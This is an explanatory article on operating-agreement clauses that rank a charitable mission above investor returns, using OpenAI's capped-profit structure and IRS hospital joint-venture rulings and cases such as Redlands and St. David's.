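# Operating-agreement clauses that put a charitable mission above investor returns

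## How partnership and company agreements set managers' duties

A mission-priority clause is a term in a company's founding contract that ranks a charitable mission above the owners' profit. Such clauses appear where a nonprofit controls a business that also takes money from outside investors. The best-known example is from OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, which began as a charity in 2015 and announced a for-profit arm in 2019 to raise capital. Investors in that arm signed agreements that put the mission first, and were warned that it would be wise to view their money "in the spirit of a donation".

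The legal force of such a term depends on the rest of the contract and on the legal rules that apply to anything the contract doesn't cover. For OpenAI, which operates from San Francisco, those rules come mainly from Delaware, as they do for many American companies.

### Who manages and who only invests

Delaware limited partnerships and limited liability companies (LLCs) are both based on a private contract among the owners. This contract is called a partnership agreement in a limited partnership and an operating agreement in an LLC. In an ordinary corporation, the stockholders elect a board that manages the company. The owners of a limited partnership or an LLC can instead agree to let almost anyone manage it.

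A limited partnership has general partners and limited partners. The general partner runs the business and is liable to creditors for its debts, though they must usually pursue the partnership's assets first. Under the Delaware Code's *Subchapter IV. General Partners*, a general partner need not contribute money or share in the profits. It may also delegate its management powers, even irrevocably.

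Limited partners supply capital and receive payouts. They can lose what they put in, but under the Delaware Code's *Subchapter III. Limited Partners* they are not liable for the partnership's debts unless they take part in controlling the business. Even then, they are liable only to people who reasonably believed they were general partners. The subchapter lists many things a limited partner can do without taking part in control, including advising the general partner, voting on a sale of assets and voting to remove the general partner.

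The list does not give limited partners any rights, however. They vote only where the statute or an agreement provides for a vote, or where the general partner chooses to ask them, and a partnership agreement can leave them with no vote at all. They can remove a general partner only as the partnership agreement allows. They have a right to information, including a copy of the agreement and a true account of the partnership's finances, subject to reasonable limits and to the general partner's right to keep trade secrets confidential.

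An LLC has members instead of partners, and no member answers for its debts merely by being one. Under the Delaware Code's *Subchapter IV. Managers*, the members run the company themselves unless they agree otherwise. Their say is in proportion to their share of the profits, and holders of more than half decide. The operating agreement can replace that arrangement with a manager, chosen in whatever way the agreement provides. A member entitled to 49 percent of the profits, or 90 percent, may then have no say in running the company. ("Manager" from here on covers an LLC's manager and a partnership's general partner alike, and "operating agreement" covers both contracts.)

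Either form therefore lets one party hold all of the power and little of the money, which is what a charity needs if it wants to raise money from investors without taking orders from them. Either form also keeps the terms private. Fried and Reiter (2026) point out in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* that the certificate an LLC files with Delaware contains little detail, that the operating agreement need not be public, and that OpenAI did not file its operating agreement. Much of the argument about OpenAI's clause rests on excerpts and on the company's descriptions of itself.

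### The default duties of loyalty and care

Because a manager has power over other people's money, courts impose fiduciary duties, which are legal duties to act loyally and carefully for someone else's benefit. *Litigating Fiduciary Duty Claims* defines the duty of loyalty in an LLC as undivided loyalty to the company, whose best interests come first. The duty of care requires managers to pay proper attention and inform themselves before deciding. Delaware courts are much more forgiving of carelessness than of disloyalty.

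The source of these duties in limited partnerships is old and fairly clear. Where the limited partnership statute has no rule, the Delaware Code's *Cases not provided for in this chapter* directs courts to general partnership law and the rules of equity, and partnership law has long treated partners as fiduciaries. The source was less clear for LLCs because the matching section of their statute, as a Widener Law blog post observed, did not refer to partnership law, so judges had to derive the duties from equity alone. In *Gatz Properties v. Auriga Capital* (2012), the Delaware Supreme Court called the LLC statute ambiguous on the point.

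The state's Court of Chancery, which hears most company disputes, still found that the duties applied in *Feeley v. NHAOCG*, decided the same year. As the law firm Weil explains, the court reasoned that a managing member, like a corporate director or a trustee, holds discretionary power entrusted to it by others, and that traditional equity treats anyone in that position as a fiduciary. Delaware's legislature settled the matter in August 2013. According to the law firm CMM LLP, it added a few words on fiduciary duties to the section that fills gaps in the LLC statute.

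Under *Feeley*, managers and managing members owe the default duties but passive members do not, so an investor who merely holds a stake can put its own interests first. The dispute concerned a real-estate venture with two members, one of them an LLC. As LexPlug's *Feeley v. Nhaocg, LLC* summarises the rule, a person or entity that controls a managing member can also be liable for disloyalty, though not for lack of care. A charity that owns the manager of a company with outside investors is in that position, so putting a shell company between itself and the business does not, by default, free it from the duty of loyalty.

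Lawyers usually interpret a manager's duty of loyalty to a for-profit company as a duty to seek value for its owners. The owners invested to get a return, so a manager who gives up profit for its own cause is serving someone else. This interpretation rests on a presumption about what the owners wanted. They can agree to something different, because Delaware lets an operating agreement change or remove these duties if the wording is clear enough.

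### The nonprofit corporation

A nonprofit corporation has no owners. It may take in more than it spends, but nobody holds shares in it or has a claim on the surplus. Its directors commonly choose their own successors. Fried and Reiter report that at OpenAI, Inc., the charity at the top of the OpenAI group, the directors were also the corporation's only voting members, with the exclusive right to elect and remove one another.

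OpenAI's nonprofit has no owners. Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz (2024) explain in *The Untold Nonprofit Story of OpenAI* that its directors owe their fiduciary duties to the nonprofit itself, in light of the charitable purposes set out in its certificate of incorporation. The founding certificate of 2015 gave the purpose as funding research, development and distribution of AI technology, with a promise that the technology would benefit the public. A decade later, in the open letter *Not for Private Gain* (2025), lawyers, nonprofit representatives and former employees quoted a version in which the purpose was to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and not to advance "the private gain of any person". OpenAI defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

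The phrase about private gain reflects federal tax law. A charity keeps its exemption under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code only if none of its net earnings go to insiders and it serves public interests, with no more than incidental benefit to private persons. It may pay fair wages, rent and interest, but it may not pay dividends or sell its property cheaply to friends. Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz note that even when an exempt charity closes, whatever remains after it pays its debts must go to another charity or to a government for public purposes.

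A charity cannot sell stock in itself, which made it hard for OpenAI to raise the money it needed. According to the open letter, it raised $130.5 million from donors as a nonprofit. In 2018, three of its founders estimated that developing AGI would take about $10 billion.

A charity can own an interest in a for-profit company, and that interest is a charitable asset. OpenAI's lawyers told California's attorney general in *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) that the nonprofit had transferred certain assets to the new company in 2019 in exchange for a stake that an independent valuation found to be of equal market value. If so, the transfer satisfied the bar on private benefit, because the charity received as much as it gave. But OpenAI wrote the letter to avert state action, and Elon Musk, a co-founder who later sued, alleges that the for-profit companies looted the charity.

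### One board, two duties

Suppose a charity controls a company that has built a profitable product, and the charity's directors come to believe that selling the product would harm the public. Loyalty to the company and its investors, as usually understood, favours selling it, but the charity's purpose is a reason to hold it back. If the same people decide for both the charity and the company, they cannot satisfy both duties, and someone can accuse them of a breach whatever they choose.

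Something close to this happened in November 2023, when OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, and most of the staff threatened to leave. Fried and Reiter recount that Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, then accused the directors of violating their fiduciary duties and told them that it "cannot be your duty to allow the company to die". One director replied that destroying the company could be consistent with the board's mission. Kwon's position fits the default duties of an LLC manager. The director was speaking as the trustee of a charity, and for a trustee the answer was at least arguable. Altman returned within days, and no court ruled on who was right.

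Fried and Reiter know of only two other firms, Ben & Jerry's and the AI developer Anthropic, with a built-in conflict between mission and investor returns comparable to OpenAI's. They contrast OpenAI with Bosch, Mozilla and Patagonia, which mission-driven entities control but which have no outside investors. They also contrast it with Hershey and Novo Nordisk, which have investors but are controlled by foundations whose aims largely coincide with making money.

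OpenAI adopted a conflict-of-interest rule that allowed only a minority of the nonprofit's directors to hold financial stakes in the partnership at one time. Only directors without stakes could vote on decisions where investors' interests and the mission might conflict, including decisions about payouts. The rule deals with directors who might profit personally, but it doesn't help a director without a stake who still owes loyalty to both the investors and the mission. The mission-priority clause addresses that second problem by having the investors agree that the mission outranks their returns.

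### OpenAI's chain of control from 2019 to 2025

The nonprofit, OpenAI, Inc., owned a small company called OpenAI GP LLC, which managed the operating company. The operating company employed most of the staff and did the research. Investors and employees held interests in it that entitled them to a share of any profits, up to a cap, but gave them no control.

The names below the nonprofit changed over time, which has caused some confusion. OpenAI (2025) gave the formation dates in its court filings against Musk:

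| Entity | Formed | Role |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Inc. | December 8, 2015 | Nonprofit parent, whose board controlled the rest |
| OpenAI GP LLC | September 19, 2018 | Manager |
| OpenAI, L.P. | September 19, 2018 | Original capped-profit company; became OpenAI OpCo, LLC on January 23, 2023 |
| OpenAI Global, LLC | December 28, 2022 | Later capped-profit company, in which Microsoft held its stake |

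Fried and Reiter date OpenAI Global to 2019, but according to the filing, Microsoft invested its first $1 billion that year in OpenAI, L.P. The shift from partnership to LLC made little difference to control, because OpenAI GP LLC was the partnership's general partner and the LLC's manager.

The general partner was technically the nonprofit's subsidiary, OpenAI GP LLC, although OpenAI (2019) named the nonprofit itself as general partner when it announced the partnership. OpenAI's *Form 990*, the nonprofit's tax return for 2021, lists the subsidiary as a "disregarded entity", meaning that federal tax law treats it as part of its owner. A charity usually uses such a shell to protect its own assets, because a general partner is liable for the partnership's debts.

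OpenAI separated ownership from control. According to TechRepublic's *How OpenAI’s Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters*, by September 2025 a holding company pooled the interests of the nonprofit, employees and investors and owned most of OpenAI Global. Microsoft owned the rest, which Fried and Reiter put at 49 percent. Under the default rule for LLCs, a share of that size would have given Microsoft nearly half the votes, but because OpenAI GP LLC was the manager, Microsoft's share gave it no part in management. Its only place on the nonprofit's board was a non-voting observer's seat, which it gave up in July 2024.

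OpenAI negotiated the cap on returns with each investor in advance. The cap for the first round was 100 times the investment, and the company expected to set lower multiples later. Someone who put in $10 million in that round could receive at most $1 billion, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit. The nonprofit also held a capped stake that it had received in exchange for its assets. ProMarket cites an estimate that the structure attracted more than $20 billion in all.

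A cap on investors' returns affects how profits are divided only if the company is very successful. It doesn't settle how much the company should spend on safety research in the years before, when that spending may reduce what investors eventually receive. During those years the mission depended on the nonprofit's control of the company, which was unusually direct. In a corporation, even a majority stockholder must work through a board that has its own duties, but here the manager was the nonprofit's own subsidiary. The arrangement lasted until October 2025, when the for-profit became a public benefit corporation with conventional stock.

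While the arrangement lasted, the nonprofit's directors had the power to put the mission first, but they may not have been required to. A clause that ranks mission above profit might oblige managers to follow the mission, or it might only protect those who choose to. If a manager ignores the clause, it can be enforced only if someone has the legal right to sue. Investors have little reason to sue a manager for favoring profit, and the nonprofit would be suing a company that it runs.

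## What OpenAI's agreements told investors

OpenAI put its mission-priority clause at the front of its contracts. When it announced the partnership in March 2019, OpenAI wrote that the paperwork for investors and employees started with "big purple boxes", and it published an image of one. Later versions appeared at the front of OpenAI Global, LLC's operating agreement and on the cover of the agreement of Aestas, LLC (2023), a company that held employees' interests.

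The OpenAI Global notice opens with a donation warning in three short lines, followed by a paragraph about the mission that ends with a reference to Section 6.4 of the agreement. Some passages give the company a power or take a right away from investors, others only disclose a risk, and one sentence arguably imposes a duty.

### The mission paragraph

The paragraph opens by stating that the company "exists to advance" the nonprofit's mission of ensuring that safe AGI is developed and benefits all of humanity. This statement of purpose rebuts the presumption that the owners of a for-profit company want as much money from it as possible, though it doesn't require anyone to do anything. A manager accused of neglecting investors' returns can reply that the investors joined a company with a different purpose.

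The mission in this sentence is slightly broader than the purpose in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation. Under the certificate, the nonprofit is to ensure that AGI benefits humanity, and AI research is one means of doing so. The operating agreement makes developing safe AGI part of the mission itself. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, from lawyers and former employees, insisted that building AGI is not OpenAI's mission, and Chan Loui argued that the nonprofit's purpose was never to be first to develop AGI. A manager could cite the operating agreement against both and argue that almost any spending or fundraising that brings safe AGI closer serves the mission.

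Under the next provision, the company's duties to the mission and to the principles of OpenAI's Charter "take precedence over any obligation to generate a profit". The Internal Revenue Service had already described a similar term in a 1998 ruling on hospital joint ventures. In a follow-up letter, Not For Private Gain argued that OpenAI had used the provision to bind the company by contract to put the mission and the Charter above all else.

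That is the natural reading, because ranking a duty makes little sense unless someone has it. But the drafters did not write that anyone "shall" advance the mission, and they did not name a person to whom the company owes the duty. They also ranked the mission above only an obligation to make a profit, so the company still had to repay its lenders and honour its contracts with customers, even if the money would have done more for the mission elsewhere.

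The Charter, a statement of principles that OpenAI adopted in April 2018, complicates the ranking further because its principles can conflict. According to The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026), they include broadly distributed benefits, long-term safety and technical leadership. A manager can cite the Charter either to delay a product over safety concerns or to release it early to stay ahead of rivals. The notice puts both safety and technical leadership above profit but does not rank one above the other.

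The statement that the company "may never make a profit" discloses a risk, and the statement that it is "under no obligation to do so" removes investors' right to complain merely that it failed to pursue profit. Taken literally, the second statement leaves no duty to seek profit for the mission to outrank. The overlap is probably deliberate. If a court found such a duty despite the disclaimer, the ranking would still put it below the mission.

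The last substantive sentence lets the company reinvest "any or all" of its cash flow in research and development, or in related expenses, "without any obligation to the Members". Chan Loui reads this to mean that the company has no obligation to make distributions, which are payouts to the owners. Under Delaware's default rule, an LLC's members are entitled to payouts during the company's life only if the agreement provides for them. The sentence goes further by making it hard for a member to argue that a manager who keeps all the cash is being disloyal.

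The managers' power to spend the company's cash on research, development and related expenses has no time limit. An investor might receive nothing for decades, because the cap on returns sets a maximum but no minimum. The power doesn't cover gifts, so if the managers wanted to give cash to another charity for the sake of the mission, they would have to rely on the clause that ranks the mission above investor returns.

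Many ambitious start-ups also reinvest everything. Their investors accept years without payouts because research raises the company's value and they can sell their stakes later. A manager who cared only about investors' eventual wealth could therefore use the power to reinvest everything as freely as one devoted to the mission. OpenAI's investors differ in that they gave up the argument that payouts must eventually begin.

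Apart from the sentence that ranks the mission first, the paragraph states a purpose, gives the company freedom or warns investors. Anyone who argues that the notice obliged OpenAI to follow its mission has to rely mostly on that sentence.

### "In the spirit of a donation"

The donation warning begins with the disclosures that investing in OpenAI Global is high-risk and that investors could lose their capital contribution and see no return. A start-up fund might give its own investors a similar warning.

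In the third line, the unusual one, OpenAI advised investors to treat their money "in the spirit of a donation" and to bear in mind that nobody could be sure how much money would matter once AGI existed. The German technology site heise's *Investments are donations* presented this uncertainty, rather than the chance that OpenAI might fail, as the reason for the whole warning. That reason fits only the third line, because the first two concern ordinary loss and do not depend on AGI.

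The remark about money describes the risk that a company builds AGI, earns enormous profits and pays its investors in full, but the payout matters less than they expected. For instance, if AGI made most goods very cheap, extra wealth might buy little that people could not get anyway. OpenAI did not explain which changes it had in mind, and the warning does not define AGI.

OpenAI's investors, unlike donors, acquired a financial claim, which entitled them to profits up to a cap. The third line advises investors on how to think about their investment, but it does not let the company refuse a payout it otherwise owes, even after AGI arrives. Its main legal use is as evidence if an investor later claims that OpenAI promised a safe or conventional return. The investor would have to explain why the contract began with the opposite message.

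In the donation warning, OpenAI told investors only that the future was hard to predict, but under other terms Microsoft stood to lose something specific when AGI arrived. TechRepublic reported in 2025 that OpenAI's board had the power to determine when the company had attained AGI, and that Microsoft's existing licences to its technology would then end. The two companies had agreed on a definition of AGI in a 36-page contract in 2019, which became public at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI in 2026. *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle* (Lopatto and Field, 2026) quotes the contract's definition, which is nearly the same as OpenAI's own.

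Investors don't seem to have treated their money as a gift. Microsoft negotiated maximum payouts that add up to $92 billion on its first three investments, by the figures in Ithildin's *Musk v Altman 4:24-cv-04722*, an anonymous digest of filings in Musk's lawsuit:

| Microsoft's investment | Amount | Maximum payout | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | $1 billion | $20 billion | 20 |
| March 2021 | $2 billion | $12 billion | 6 |
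| January 2023 | $10 billion | $60 billion, rising 20 percent a year from January 2025 | 6 at first |

The warning also appeared in a draft term sheet that Altman sent Musk in August 2018, before the partnership's public launch. Musk's money manager, Jared Birchall, called it a "pretty plain vanilla for-profit structure", The Verge reported. His reaction is one sign that the warning did little to make the deal feel like charity to a professional investor, though he may have paid little attention to the purple box and focused on the financial terms.

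The cover of the Aestas, LLC agreement has the mission paragraph but no donation warning, probably because the warning is about losing a capital contribution and many of the members had not made one. Employees usually earned their interests by working. Under the agreement's standard schedule, a quarter of these interests vested after the first year and the rest vested monthly over the next three years.

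The Aestas agreement also gave employees a way to make money even if the company reinvested everything it earned. The manager could organise a "tender offer", in which buyers acquired vested interests from employees. The manager decided who could sell, how much, when and at what price. Outside a tender offer, a member could not transfer an interest without the company's consent.

### Who has the duty

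The three known versions of the mission paragraph are much alike, but they differ on who has the duty to the mission:

| Notice | Date | Who has the duty | Who gives up claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI LP | Published March 2019 | The general partner | Limited partners, meaning investors and employees |
| OpenAI Global, LLC | December 28, 2022, or later | "The Company", OpenAI Global | Its members |
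| Aestas, LLC | April 10, 2023 | "The Company", Aestas | Its members |

The change looks like a by-product of OpenAI's move from a partnership to an LLC. Lawyers adapting a partnership agreement would replace "limited partners" with "members", and might replace "general partner" with "company" instead of "manager" without intending a substantive change. The effect could still be significant, because the manager makes the company's decisions and by default owes the duties of loyalty and care.

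The partnership version of the term deals directly with the general partner's duties. If a limited partner complained that the general partner had sacrificed profits, the general partner could cite it in defense. The term would also help someone who accused the general partner of neglecting the mission.

Under the LLC versions, both arguments need an extra step. A manager owes loyalty to the company, which exists for the mission, so loyalty means serving the mission. A court might well accept this, but an investor could answer that the notice frees only "the Company" from any obligation to make a profit and leaves the manager's own duties to investors unchanged. If someone tried to enforce the mission and the company had broken the duty, any damages would come out of money that could have served the mission.

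In 2019, OpenAI also failed to distinguish the partnership from its general partner. The purple box concerned the general partner, but the surrounding text referred to the partnership's "primary fiduciary obligation" to advance the aims of the Charter. Fiduciary duties normally fall on whoever runs a business, not on the business itself. The caption also identified the general partner as the nonprofit, when it was the nonprofit's subsidiary, OpenAI GP LLC. This matters because the nonprofit already had a charitable purpose to follow, so a contractual duty to the mission adds little to its obligations. The same duty adds much more to the obligations of a subsidiary that manages a for-profit company.

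The Aestas notice is odder, because Aestas did no AI research and existed to hold interests in the group. Ithildin places it above OpenAI Global in the chain of ownership, as a member of a holding company. Under its notice, Aestas may reinvest OpenAI Global's cash flow as well as its own. As a part-owner, Aestas had no evident power to do that, but OpenAI GP LLC did because it managed both companies.

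The sentence makes more sense as a waiver by employees. An operating agreement binds its own members and managers, and an employee with a stake in Aestas was not a member of OpenAI Global. OpenAI therefore needed a separate term to stop employees from objecting when the operating company spent its cash on research. This is probably why OpenAI repeated the mission paragraph at different levels of the group.

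### "Always comes first"

OpenAI described the clause to the public in stronger terms than the contracts use. In its 2019 announcement, it said that all investors and employees sign agreements under which the partnership's obligation to the Charter "always comes first", even if they lose some or all of their stake as a result. The word "always" does not appear in the LLC notices, which place the mission ahead only of profit.

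OpenAI also wrote in the announcement that it was committed to the mission "legally and personally", but that it might update its implementation as the world changed. This left OpenAI free to change the structure that was meant to secure the priorities it had promised.

In the announcement, OpenAI cited its Charter commitment to avoid a competitive race that would make safety harder to prioritise. To avoid such a race, it was willing to merge with an organisation that shared its values, even if investors received nothing. The managers' freedom to reinvest cash in research would not cover such a merger, so they would have to justify it on the grounds that the mission ranks above profit.

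Members of Aestas, LLC did not individually sign its amended agreement in April 2023. OpenAI GP LLC signed it as manager and again on the members' behalf as their "attorney-in-fact", someone with legal authority to sign for others. Altman signed as the subsidiary's chief executive. Members may have granted the authority to sign for them in earlier paperwork, but they did not each have to approve the new text.

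### The voting rule for directors

The companion rule on conflicts of interest allowed only a minority of directors to hold financial stakes, and barred those directors from voting when investors' interests might conflict with the mission. In March 2019 the board had eight members, so no more than three could hold stakes. Three members were employees: Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever. If all three had held stakes, the five outside directors would have decided any question about payouts.

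OpenAI promised that a majority of its board would be independent, but Chan Loui points out that this meant only that those directors held no equity in the for-profit. The rule was stricter than the usual practice at start-ups, where founders and investors with large stakes often control the board. However, a chief executive without equity would still qualify as independent, even though his salary, reputation and power depended on the company. Altman told Musk in a 2022 text message, described by The Verge, that he had never had any equity.

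The rule, as OpenAI announced it, also did not clearly bar Reid Hoffman, one of the outside directors, from voting on matters that affected two investors he was connected to. His charitable foundation was among the partnership's first investors, but a foundation's investment is not its founder's personal property. He also sat on Microsoft's board when Microsoft invested in July 2019, but that seat was not itself a stake in the partnership.

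The rule also did not control how the remaining directors voted. A director with no stake might still favour investors, perhaps because the company needed more money from them. OpenAI did not say in its announcement whether the rule was in the partnership agreement or in the nonprofit's own policies. If it was only a board policy, the directors could probably have changed it without asking investors, who would have had little basis for enforcing it.

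### What Section 6.4 might settle

The terms that had the most legal effect were probably in the body of the agreements rather than in the notices at the front. Both LLC notices refer readers to Section 6.4 "for additional details". A notice at the front of a contract is usually a summary, and courts tend to give more weight to a specific term than to a general one. On the Aestas, LLC cover, the mission paragraph sits directly above standard warnings about securities law, where one would expect a disclosure.

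The public copy of the Aestas agreement does not include Section 6.4. It contains only the cover, nine consecutive pages and a signature page. The nine pages run from near the end of Section 6 to the heading of the first part of Section 8. They mainly cover transfers and departures, including a term that cancels a departing member's interests unless the member releases the company and other members from legal claims.

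Published accounts of the exhibits in the 2026 trial do not contain the section. The Verge's list of documents released through May 1 includes the Charter and the 2018 draft term sheet, but no partnership or operating agreement. Lopatto and Field reported that jurors later watched a recorded deposition in which Robert Wu identified legal documents about the partnership's formation, which established that the board had approved the 2018 agreement. The court record may therefore include a full copy, but the coverage of Wu's testimony does not give the wording of the agreement's mission term.

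Without the text of Section 6.4, readers can't tell how much choice the managers had. A manager who chases profit at the mission's expense has broken the contract if the section requires putting the mission first, but may have acted lawfully if it only permits considering the mission. The public pages of the Aestas agreement repeatedly leave decisions to the company's "sole and absolute discretion", but they also contain many firm requirements, so either kind of term would fit the document's style.

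It is also unclear whether the manager still owed investors any loyalty. Removing fiduciary duties takes clear language, and neither LLC notice mentions those duties. Section 6.4 might remove them, redirect them to the nonprofit, or leave them in place except where the mission conflicts with profit. It might also resolve who has the duty by applying the priority to the manager as well as the company.

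Even a leaked copy of the Aestas section would not answer these questions for every investor, because OpenAI Global had its own agreement with its own Section 6.4. Microsoft had far more bargaining power than an employee joining Aestas, so the two sections may differ even though the two notices are nearly identical.

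## The tax rule that asks charities to write such clauses

OpenAI's agreements, which ranked mission above profit, had a precedent two decades earlier in the tax treatment of hospitals. In 1998 the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), which decides whether American charities are exempt from federal income tax, explained how a charity could go into business with an investor and stay exempt. Its answer included a mission-priority clause, which it illustrated with a hospital company whose directors had to put the community's health ahead of the owners' returns.

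### Why tax law looks at a charity's partners

To stay exempt, a charity must operate "exclusively" for charitable purposes. In practice, an insubstantial part of its activities may serve other purposes. But the Supreme Court held in 1945 that a single substantial non-charitable purpose destroys the exemption, however much good the organisation does.

A partnership pays no income tax. Its profits and losses pass to the partners, and the IRS often treats its activities as theirs too. *Rev. Rul. 98-15* (1998) bases this partly on a 1961 case in which a man had lent money to his partnership and wanted to deduct the unpaid loan as a business debt. The Tax Court allowed the deduction because a partner in a business is individually engaged in that business. The IRS applies the same reasoning to charities. If a charity puts its hospital into a joint company and the company turns poor patients away,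 the charity is treated for tax purposes as turning them away. The rule also covers LLCs with two or more members, which count as partnerships for tax purposes unless they elect to be taxed as corporations.

Until about 1980, the IRS did not let a charity be the general partner in a partnership with private investors. Sanders (2005), in *Health Care Joint Ventures between Tax-Exempt Organizations and for-Profit Entities*, gives three reasons: the charity would share profits with private people, expose charitable assets to the partnership's debts, and owe the limited partners a fiduciary duty to further their financial interests. *Whole Hospital Joint Ventures*, a training text for IRS staff by Salins, Kindell and Friedlander, traces the fiduciary objection to a 1975 memorandum in which the agency's lawyers called that duty inherently incompatible with tax exemption. A clause that puts the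 charitable mission first removes much of the conflict between the two.

The ban ended with a case in which control was the deciding issue. Plumstead Theatre Society, a nonprofit, was co-producing a play at the Kennedy Center in Washington and could not raise its share of the costs. It formed a limited partnership and served as general partner, while two individuals and a company invested as limited partners. The IRS refused to treat the theatre as tax-exempt. The Tax Court ruled for the theatre in 1980, and a federal appeals court agreed in 1982. According to Sanders, the Tax Court relied on safeguards in the partnership agreement. The price was reasonable, the theatre did not have to repay the investors' capital, and the investors had little or no control over the partnership. No investor, or officer of an investor, was a director or officer of the theatre.

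These safeguards did not include a clause ranking art above profit, so a charity that is the only general partner, with passive investors, may be able to keep its exemption without such a clause.

In 1983 the IRS replaced its ban with a two-part test. The partnership must serve a charitable purpose, and its terms must let the charity act exclusively for that purpose, with only incidental benefit to the investors.

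### The two hospitals of 1998

In the 1990s, for-profit hospital chains began to offer charities a new kind of deal. Salins and colleagues describe how the charity put its entire hospital into a joint company, and the chain contributed cash or hospitals of its own. Each side usually took half of the company and half of the board seats. The chain or its affiliate ran the hospital from day to day, so a chain could gain control of a hospital for half its value in cash.

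The IRS responded in March 1998 with a ruling about two invented hospitals. In both cases a charity and a for-profit chain form an LLC, the charity contributes everything it operates, and each owner receives a stake equal in value to its contribution. Both charities plan to spend their payouts on grants for community health and care for the poor. Only one of them keeps its exemption:

| | Situation 1: exemption kept | Situation 2: exemption lost |
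|---|---|---|
| Board | Three members chosen by the charity, two by the chain | Three members chosen by each |
| Stated purpose | Promoting the health of a broad cross section of the community | Running health facilities and related activities |
| Ranking of duties | Duty to the charitable purpose "overrides" any duty to the owners' financial benefit | None |
| Day-to-day manager | Unrelated firm; renewal every five years by mutual consent | The chain's subsidiary; renewal every five years at its own discretion |
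| Payouts to owners | The board decides | A required minimum; the board decides on anything more |
| Contracts needing board approval | Those above a fixed sum | Only "unusually large" ones |

The charity in Situation 1 passes because it has both a board majority and the clause. Its three appointees can set the budget, change the hospital's services and refuse to renew the manager's contract without the votes of the chain's two. If they keep an unprofitable clinic open, the chain can't easily accuse them of disloyalty, since the agreement requires them to serve the community "without regard to the consequences for maximizing profitability".

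The charity in Situation 2 fails even though its hospital might treat the same patients. Nothing in the agreement stops the company from refusing care to people who can't pay. The charity's three appointees can block a proposal, but they need a vote from the chain's side to start a new service. They also rely for information on a chief executive and a finance chief who used to work for the chain, and the chain's subsidiary can keep itself in place as manager. The IRS held that the charity could not establish that its activities through the company furthered charitable purposes. Because the burden of proof is on the charity, the IRS does not have to show that the hospital ever turned anyone away.

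Because every fact favours the same charity, the comparison doesn't show how much the clause matters on its own. Salins and Friedlander, in a later training text, *Update on Health Care Joint Venture Arrangements*, suggest that it matters fairly little. They concluded that requiring the manager to operate within community-benefit guidelines would not be enough to repair Situation 2, since the manager would still belong to the chain.

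The IRS also assumed that the agreement in Situation 1 was "legal, binding, and enforceable under applicable state law", so it did not decide whether any particular state would enforce such a clause. It needed this assumption because the directors' duties come from state law. Salins and Friedlander explain that, without an explicit ranking, a dispute could end in a finding that the directors had a fiduciary duty to maximise profits. The same could happen if the ranking were unenforceable, and the directors who form the charity's majority would then owe a duty to the chain when they voted. Sanders adds that where a state's law does not allow such terms, the parties would have to form the company in another state.

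### What the courts found missing

In *Redlands Surgical Services v. Commissioner of Internal Revenue*, which the United States Tax Court decided in 1999, the charity had neither a clause putting its charitable mission above investor returns nor voting control. Its only activity was a stake in an outpatient surgery centre in Redlands, California. The charity's parent, which also owned the local nonprofit hospital, formed a partnership in 1990 with a subsidiary of Surgical Care Affiliates, a for-profit chain. That partnership bought 61 percent of the centre and became the general partner of the older partnership that ran it. Most of the remaining owners were doctors at the hospital.

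The agreement mentioned the parent's goals of high-quality and affordable care only in the introductory "whereas" clauses. The court held that these clauses expressed one side's aims and not a shared commitment. Nothing in the binding terms put charitable purposes ahead of economic ones. The older partnership's agreement let the general partner amend it to comply with the law only if the changes did not materially reduce the limited partners' returns.

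The charity's powers did not make up for this. Each side chose two of the four managing directors, and deadlocks went to arbitrators who had no duty to consider any charitable aim. An affiliate of the chain managed the centre for 6 percent of gross revenue, under a contract of at least 15 years that the affiliate could extend by ten more. The charity could not end the contract for breach without the vote of a director chosen by the chain.

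The charity replied that the Tax Court should look at what the centre did, not at who controlled it. The court rejected that argument, and the centre's conduct would have been unlikely to win the case anyway. The centre provided no free care, and patients on Medi-Cal, California's insurance programme for the poor, accounted for only 0.8 percent of its procedures. The court did not treat any one factor as crucial. The Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the region, affirmed the decision on the Tax Court's grounds in *Redlands Surgical Services v. Commissioner of Internal Revenue* (2001).

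St. David's, a charity that ran a hospital in Austin, Texas, negotiated better terms when it formed a partnership with the hospital chain HCA in 1996. Section 3.2 of their agreement listed what the manager "shall" do: accept patients on government insurance, treat emergencies regardless of ability to pay, keep the medical staff open to qualified doctors and provide public health programmes. The government's lawyers objected that the section did not expressly rank these duties above other goals. The Fifth Circuit disagreed in *St. David's Health Care System v. United States of America* (2003), holding that "shall" was mandatory, that the duties were specific, and that the wording appeared to satisfy the 1998 ruling.

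But the judges added that the section could not protect the charity "standing alone". It was useful only if St. David's could enforce it, and they went through the charity's powers one by one:

- St. David's could sue, but the judges doubted that it would go to court each time the manager made a decision that conflicted with the section.
- It chose half of the board, which let it block major decisions but not make them. The board had no power over daily operations.
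- It could remove the chief executive. Yet he had apparently failed to produce a required report on charity care for 1996, and St. David's did not claim to have punished him.
- It could ask to dissolve the partnership, but only after a change in the law. Neither partner could then compete in the Austin area for two years, which HCA would survive and St. David's would not.

The manager was an HCA subsidiary with a contract that ran until 2050. The Fifth Circuit found it too uncertain whether St. David's had lost control to settle the question without a trial, and sent the case back. A jury ruled for the charity in March 2004, as the legal news site Mondaq reported, even though HCA entities owned 54.1 percent of the partnership. The government's appeal ended in a settlement, so no higher court ruled on whether a firm clause and half the votes give a charity enough control.

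### Smaller ventures and housing

The strict test applies when a charity conducts most of its work through the joint company. In the IRS's *Rev. Rul. 2004-51* (2004), a university and a video-training company each own half of an LLC that offers seminars for schoolteachers, and each choose three of the LLC's six directors. The agreement has no mission-priority clause, but the university keeps its exemption because the seminars are an insubstantial part of its activities.

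The ruling also held that the university owed no tax on its share of the LLC's income. Charities pay tax on income from a business that is not substantially related to their purpose. The university owed none partly because it alone approved the curriculum, materials and instructors, while its partner chose the locations and camera operators. The agreement also barred the LLC from any activity that would endanger the university's exemption. Another article on Mondaq noted that charities had felt bound to fit even small ventures to the 1998 ruling, and predicted that they could now offer investors looser terms.

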